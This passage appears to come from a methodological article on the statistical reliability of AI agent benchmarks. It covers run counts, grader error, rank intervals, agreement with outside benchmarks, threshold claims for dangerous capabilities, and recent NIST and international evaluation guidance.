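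The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the chance of detection. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between full runs of SWE-bench Verified and an improvement of 2 points, the result is 8.8, which rounds up to the nine runs mentioned earlier. A 95% chance of detection would require 15 runs.

Because this calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, a plan for a claim about other tasks must also allow for an improvement that varies from task to task. The variance of the measured improvement is then:

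(variance of the improvement between tasks + 2 × within-task variance ÷ *k*) ÷ *n*

A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies a within-task variance of 0.1125. For an average improvement of 2 points, the number of runs needed rises quickly:

| Standard deviation of the improvement between tasks | Runs of each version on 500 tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 9 |
| 10 points | 15 |
| 15 points | 76 |
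| 16 points or more | No number is enough |

The last row is not an extreme case. If the new version always solves 15 tasks that the old one always failed, and always fails 5 that the old one always solved, the average improvement is 2 points and its standard deviation across tasks is 20 points. Even with unlimited runs, the developer would need about 780 tasks to show that the improvement extends to new tasks.

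Adding tasks can also require far fewer attempts than adding runs. At a standard deviation of 15 points, 1,000 tasks would need eight runs of each version, or 8,000 attempts per version, while 500 tasks would need 76 runs, or 38,000 attempts.

### Adding graders to the plan

The projections above leave out grader error, so they are too optimistic for benchmarks where graders disagree. If the model×grader term is large, adding tasks helps only up to a limit, as it does with one scaffold.

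In the *CyclicJudge* data, one judge and very many questions gave an Eρ² of 0.57 on MT-Bench and 0.74 on MindEval. The only error left is the judge×model interaction, and averaging over n judges divides its variance by n. Three judges would raise Eρ² to roughly 0.80 on MT-Bench, and two would raise it to roughly 0.85 on MindEval.

Adding judges doesn't require more runs, or even more judgments if the judges split the tasks among themselves. Having every judge grade every run costs more but also reduces the error from inconsistent grading of individual runs. Running an agent usually costs far more than having a judge grade the run, so regrading saved runs is often the cheapest addition to an evaluation plan.

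To know whether regrading is worthwhile, an evaluator has to separate inconsistent grading from luck in the run. As Hardy and colleagues point out, this requires both repeated runs and repeated grades. A pilot could run some tasks twice in the same setup and have the judge grade each run twice. Differences between two grades of the same run can only come from the grader.

A benchmark graded by a test suite usually has no other grader, and writing a second, independent suite is expensive. The evaluator can treat the suite as fixed, but the claim is then about passing these tests rather than solving the tasks. The D study has no term for errors that all graders share, so the budget also needs a separate item for human review of a sample of passes and failures from every model.

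## What rankings and thresholds the scores can support

A reliability coefficient of 0.75 is easier to interpret when converted into the probability that the evaluation ranks two models correctly.

### From a coefficient to the chance of the right order

For two randomly chosen models, the true gap is the difference between their universe scores, and the observed gap is the difference between their evaluation scores. The evaluation orders the models correctly when the two gaps have the same sign.

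The correlation between observed and universe scores is √Eρ², and the observed and true gaps between models have the same correlation. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, we can picture each pair of models as a point in a round cloud, with two straight lines through the cloud's centre. A point's position along one line gives the true gap, and its position along the other gives the observed gap. The correlation is the cosine of the angle between the lines. The two gaps have opposite signs only for points in two opposite wedges, each as wide as that angle.

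When Eρ² is 0.75, the correlation is 0.866, which is the cosine of 30 degrees. The two wedges cover 60 of the 360 degrees, so the evaluation gets one pair in six wrong and 83% right. In general, with angles in radians:

chance of the right order = ½ + arcsin(√Eρ²) ÷ π

| Eρ² | Right order | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 63% | Models on Online-Mind2Web |
| 0.25 | 67% | Models on the composite score in *Safety Under Scaffolding* |
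| 0.44 | 73% | Models on one HAL benchmark, with 50 tasks and one scaffold |
| 0.75 | 83% | Models on nine HAL benchmarks, with 450 tasks and one scaffold |
| 0.95 | 93% | Systems on a typical HAL benchmark |

Guessing would get 50% right, and getting 95% right takes an Eρ² of about 0.98. (The earlier formula for two scaffolds has no square root because it compares two noisy rankings with each other, not a noisy ranking with the true one.)

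### Why neighbours are harder to order

Many random pairs match a strong model with a weak one, and almost any evaluation orders those correctly. If the universe scores of 54 models follow a normal distribution, two random models are 1.1 standard deviations apart on average, but two neighbours on a leaderboard are only about 0.09 apart. With an Eρ² of 0.75, the evaluation orders neighbours correctly about 54% of the time. An Eρ² of 0.95 raises this only to about 60%.

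For two particular models, the standard error of the gap is more useful than the coefficient. In the invented coding benchmark, a relative error variance of 0.0066 gave a standard error of 11.5 percentage points. The chance of the right order then depends on the size of the true lead:

| True lead | Right order |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 57% |
| 5 points | 67% |
| 10 points | 81% |
| 20 points | 96% |

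Readers of a leaderboard, by contrast, see the observed lead and want to know the true one. Since Eρ² is 0.60 in this example, only 60% of the variance in observed gaps comes from real differences. If model A scores 10 points more than model B, the best estimate of its true lead is 6 points, with a standard deviation of 8.9, and the chance that A is the better model is 75%. These estimates assume nothing else is known about the two models.

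### Rank intervals and ties

A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that model A is better than model B for any pair of models. Each posterior draw contains an effect for every model, so an analyst can rank the models within each draw. The share of draws in which A ranks above B is the probability that A is better. If a model ranks between 8th and 25th in 95% of the draws, its 95% rank interval is 8 to 25.

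Hardy and colleagues did this for HAL and found wide rank intervals. For many neighbouring models, the probability that one is better than the other is close to one half. Some models move to a different quarter of the ranking when the analysis adjusts for tasks and scaffolds. On several benchmarks, the interval for the model variance reaches zero, so the data are compatible with no real differences between the models.

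An evaluator can also build rank intervals from ordinary significance tests, as Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) do in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*. For each model, they count how many others are significantly better and how many significantly worse, after correcting for the number of tests. Among 15 models, if 3 are significantly better than model A and 9 are significantly worse, A's rank interval is 4 to 6.

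Rank intervals depend on what counts as a repeat. Neuhof and Benjamini analyzed 15 models' results on MMLU, covering 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as an independent observation, the models had clearly separate ranks. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. The ranks were clear again when they treated the wordings as a sample of possible wordings. For agents, a rank interval computed from a single scaffold doesn't reflect how the ranks might change with other scaffolds.

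With 570,000 answers per model, even a tiny gap between two models' scores can be statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore also test whether the gap exceeds a margin chosen in advance, such as two percentage points. They count two models as tied if the gap is not clearly larger than the margin.

A common shortcut is the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and records how each model's rank varies. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% when some were. Intervals from pairwise tests contained them 98% of the time even with ties. The bootstrap is therefore least reliable for the top ranks, which readers care about most, because the best models on a leaderboard are often nearly tied.

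The same work separates a model's overall rank from its rank on a new kind of task. Testing on more kinds of task makes the overall rank more precise but does not narrow the range of ranks the model may have on a new kind. A company with an unusual use for an agent needs this second, wider range.

Tiers are easier to read than rank intervals, but their boundaries can be arbitrary. In the invented benchmark, a lead must be at least 22.5 points to be significant. If three models score 70%, 55% and 40%, the first is significantly better than the third, but the second is not significantly different from either. The second model could therefore go in the upper or the lower tier, and reporting a rank interval avoids having to choose.

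On some leaderboards, a tie for first place is the most accurate result. Bulut reports that Liu and colleagues could no longer rank the top entries on SWE-bench Verified, even with paired tests.

### HAL's ranking against four outside benchmarks

Wide intervals don't make a ranking useless, because it can still separate strong models from weak ones. To test this, Hardy and colleagues compared HAL's results with four benchmarks outside the analysis. They ranked the models in two ways: by their plain average score on HAL, and by the model effects from the pooled analysis, which adjust for the benchmarks, tasks and scaffolds that each model happened to get. Before comparing HAL with SWE-bench Verified or τ²-bench, they removed the related HAL benchmark and refitted the analysis. The table shows Kendall's tau between each HAL ranking and the outside one:

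| Outside benchmark | Models in common | Plain average | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | 7 | 0.429 | 0.714 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.524 | 0.810 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.565 | 0.765 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.333 | 0.867 |
| Average | – | 0.463 | 0.789 |

Across four comparisons, the adjusted ranking put an average of about 89% of model pairs in the same order as the outside benchmark, compared with 73% for the plain average. The adjusted ranking did better in all four, and removing any single model never reversed this result. But with so few models, the intervals for the difference are very wide, and all four include zero. On τ²-bench, the interval runs from 0 to 1.23.

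Hardy and colleagues also analyzed the four benchmarks together, with 52 observations. The adjusted ranking had a tau of 0.63 (interval 0.51 to 0.73), and the plain average had 0.43 (0.27 to 0.57). The intervals overlap slightly and many observations come from the same models, so the evidence for the adjusted ranking is only moderate.

The 89% agreement is also surprisingly high, since HAL's variance components imply that the adjusted ranking and a new benchmark would agree on roughly 70% to 78% of pairs. The models that appear on both may differ more from each other than HAL's models do in general, or the high agreement may be due to chance in small samples.

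The plain average does worse because only nine of the 54 models ran on every HAL benchmark, and a model that ran mostly on hard ones gets a low average. A simpler correction for this might have worked as well as the full analysis, but the comparison did not include one.

### Claims about a threshold

Suppose a developer won't release any model that completes 20% or more of a set of dangerous tasks. If the evaluator happens to choose unusually hard tasks, every model's score falls. The ranking stays the same, but a model that should be blocked may be released. Evaluators therefore need Φ, which counts such shifts as error, to support the claim that a model is below the 20% threshold.

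Hardy and colleagues found that Φ, which measures the dependability of absolute scores, stayed near zero on several HAL benchmarks even as more tasks made the ranking more reliable. They concluded that HAL has too little signal for any dependable absolute score. Their estimates of Φ may be too low, because the priors of the Bayesian linear model can inflate the variance attributed to scaffolds.

The pooled log-odds components give a less extreme result. For a score on one benchmark, with 100 tasks and one run per task in one scaffold, they imply:

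| The claim covers | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Any scaffold | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Only the scaffold in the test | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The 0.35 is imprecise. Moving the scaffold component across its 95% interval, while holding the others fixed, gives values from 0.18 to 0.46. Even the highest of these is too low to support a claim about a model in any scaffold, but a claim about one model in one fixed scaffold is much better supported. Whether a safety decision needs the broader claim depends on who controls the scaffold. A company that runs its own customer-service agent can keep the scaffold fixed, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't.

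Φ describes a whole group of models, so it can also mislead about a single one. Ten models that complete between 1% and 2% of the dangerous tasks would have a Φ near zero because they hardly differ, but if the absolute standard error is one point, all ten are clearly below 20%. For a single model, it is better to compare the distance from the threshold with the absolute standard error. In the invented coding benchmark, that error was 11 points, so a model would have to score at least 18 points below a threshold for 95% confidence that its true score is below it. Using a second scaffold and a second grader reduces the error to 8 points and the required distance to 13.

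A danger level raises another problem, because the universe score averages over scaffolds, while an attacker would use the best one available. Based on HAL's variance components, a model that passes a task 20% of the time with an average scaffold would pass it 46% of the time with one that suits it one standard deviation better than average. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that evaluators can underestimate a model's abilities if they don't adjust the prompts and settings to suit it. A claim that a model is below a danger level should therefore rest on the strongest scaffold the evaluator can find. Choosing the best of several scaffolds also favours lucky results, so the evaluator needs to retest the chosen one on new tasks.

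### Reliability depends on which models are compared

One objection to reliability coefficients is that they also depend on the models being compared. Hardy and colleagues accept this and present their results as statements about current leaderboards and frontier models. In the invented benchmark, a group of models half as spread out would lower Eρ² from 0.60 to 0.27.

The standard error of the gap would still be 11.5 points if the error components didn't change. Reporting this error next to the coefficient lets readers judge a comparison between models outside the original group.

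Reliability on SWE-bench Verified appears to be much lower among the best systems than across all of them. Bulut estimates a reliability of 0.99 for the abilities of the benchmark's 166 systems, whose scores run from 0.4% to 79%. His standard errors correspond to about 1.4 percentage points per system. The thirty best systems lie within 8.8 points of each other, which suggests a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Error would then account for about 40% of the variance among these thirty, so their reliability would be about 0.6. This calculation is rough, but it shows how a benchmark can have almost perfect reliability across all its systems and still fail to identify the best one.

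### A reliable score can measure the wrong thing

More seriously, a high coefficient doesn't show that a benchmark measures what people think it does. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Neither fault would lower the reliability of 0.99. A model that has memorised a solution will probably reproduce it on the next run, and a faulty test rejects the same correct solution every time. Memorisation can raise the reliability if some models have memorised many more solutions than others, because the analysis would count that difference as ability.

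Reliability is still worth measuring first, because it limits how well a score can predict anything else. If the errors in a score are unrelated to some outside result, such as success in real work, the correlation between the score and that result cannot exceed √Eρ². With an Eρ² of 0.44, the limit is 0.66, however well the tasks were chosen. A low coefficient can therefore rule out a use of the score, but even with a high coefficient, justifying a use takes evidence from outside the benchmark. Agreement with other benchmarks helps, although two public coding benchmarks may agree because both reward memorised solutions.

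### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published AI 800-2, a draft guide for evaluating language models and agents, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond their data. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University asks for reliability to be an objective of evaluation alongside accuracy.

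A second publication, AI 800-3, followed in February. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of it, recommends that evaluators state which kind of accuracy they are estimating, choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. In its analysis of 22 models, some pairs differed significantly on the questions in the benchmark but not on the wider set of similar questions. For those pairs, the benchmark result alone does not justify ranking one model above the other on the wider set.

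The International Network's July 2026 guide is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It tells them to define what they want to measure, to check that the benchmark still separates the best models and has enough items, and to compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. However, it does not cover the areas where the choice of coefficient matters most: interpreting results, testing how models tend to behave, and the extra problems of evaluating agents, such as scaffold design.

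Official evaluations already include error bars. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, reports 95% confidence intervals for success rates at exploiting software flaws. To use such an interval, a reader has to know whether it covers new tasks, new runs, new scaffolds or some combination. In November 2026, NIST opened another draft for comment, on measuring how much AI improves what people can do (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

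### Matching the evidence to the claim

Here are four common claims and the evidence each one needs. The numbers come from the HAL and SWE-bench Verified examples, so other benchmarks will need their own numbers.

| Claim | Object of measurement | What to report | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the best system on this benchmark | The system | Eρ² for systems, with rank intervals | Tasks: about 20 for an Eρ² of 0.90, and many more if the top systems are close. Test again when the scaffold changes |
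| This is the best model for agent work in general | The model | Eρ² with benchmarks and scaffolds as random facets, with rank intervals | Benchmarks and scaffolds: for an Eρ² of 0.80, nine benchmarks with about 16 tasks each, in two scaffolds |
| The new version is better than the old one | The difference between two systems | The paired difference and its standard error, rather than a coefficient | Runs on the same tasks: nine of each version to detect a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified. More tasks if the claim extends to new ones |
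| This is safe enough to deploy | The system as deployed, or the model if other people can choose the scaffold | Φ, the absolute standard error and a one-sided interval to compare with the threshold | Independent scenarios, and runs if behaviour varies between them. Several scaffolds if others can choose, human checks of the grader, and scenarios that differ in how much they look like tests |
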